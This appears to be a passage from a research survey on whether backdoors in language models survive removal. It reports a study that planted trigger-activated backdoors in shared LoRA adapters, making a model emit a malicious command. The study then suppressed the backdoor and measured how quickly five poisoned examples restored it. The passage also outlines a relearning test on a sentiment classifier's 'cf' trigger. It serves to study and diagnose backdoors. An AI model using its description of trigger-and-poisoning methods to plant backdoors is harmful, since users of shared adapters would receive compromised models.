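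Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, applied the test to language models. They planted backdoors in LoRA adapters, LoRA corrections that people share as separate files. The trigger, a comment in the prompt, made the model reply with a malicious command. They then removed the main direction in which the trigger changed each part of the adapter's output, which cut the ASR to zero. After that, they trained the model on five poisoned examples. The table gives the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

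| Starting model | ASR before | After one pass | After two passes | Average loss in first pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter, repaired | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| No adapter | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

The repaired model and one that never had a backdoor differ in ASR after the first pass over the five examples but not after the second, because two passes are enough to teach a clean model the backdoor. The test used only 12 prompts, but the 95 percent intervals for 12 successes out of 12 (76 to 100 percent) and for none (0 to 24 percent) do not overlap.

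Fu and Gao also tested whether any large change to the weights would speed up relearning. When they scrambled the directions of the backdoored adapter's weights but kept their overall size, the ASR after one pass was zero. When they reduced the adapter's remaining response to the trigger from 58 percent to 12 percent, the ASR after one pass fell from 100 percent to zero. So the fast relearning came from what was left of that response.

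In the last row of the table, clean training alone made the backdoor harder to learn. This complicates the test for ordinary fine-tuning, which could slow relearning even while leaving remains of an old backdoor. As with flip rates, the right comparison is a clean model that has had the same fine-tuning.

Fast relearning is more useful for diagnosing whether a backdoor remains than for measuring how dangerous it is, because an attacker would have to supply new poisoned examples. In this experiment, an attacker who could do that could have backdoored a clean model with one more pass.

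None of these studies ran the test on a text backdoor that a user's ordinary fine-tuning in another domain had silenced. This would be easy to do with a sentiment classifier whose "cf" backdoor had faded during fine-tuning on kettle reviews, and a clean classifier trained on the same reviews. The experimenter would train both on the same few poisoned examples and record the backdoor loss after every step. A second run should use a new trigger with the same target label. If the previously backdoored model learned the new trigger as fast as "cf", it would have retained a tendency toward the attacker's label, but not necessarily any association between "cf" and that label.
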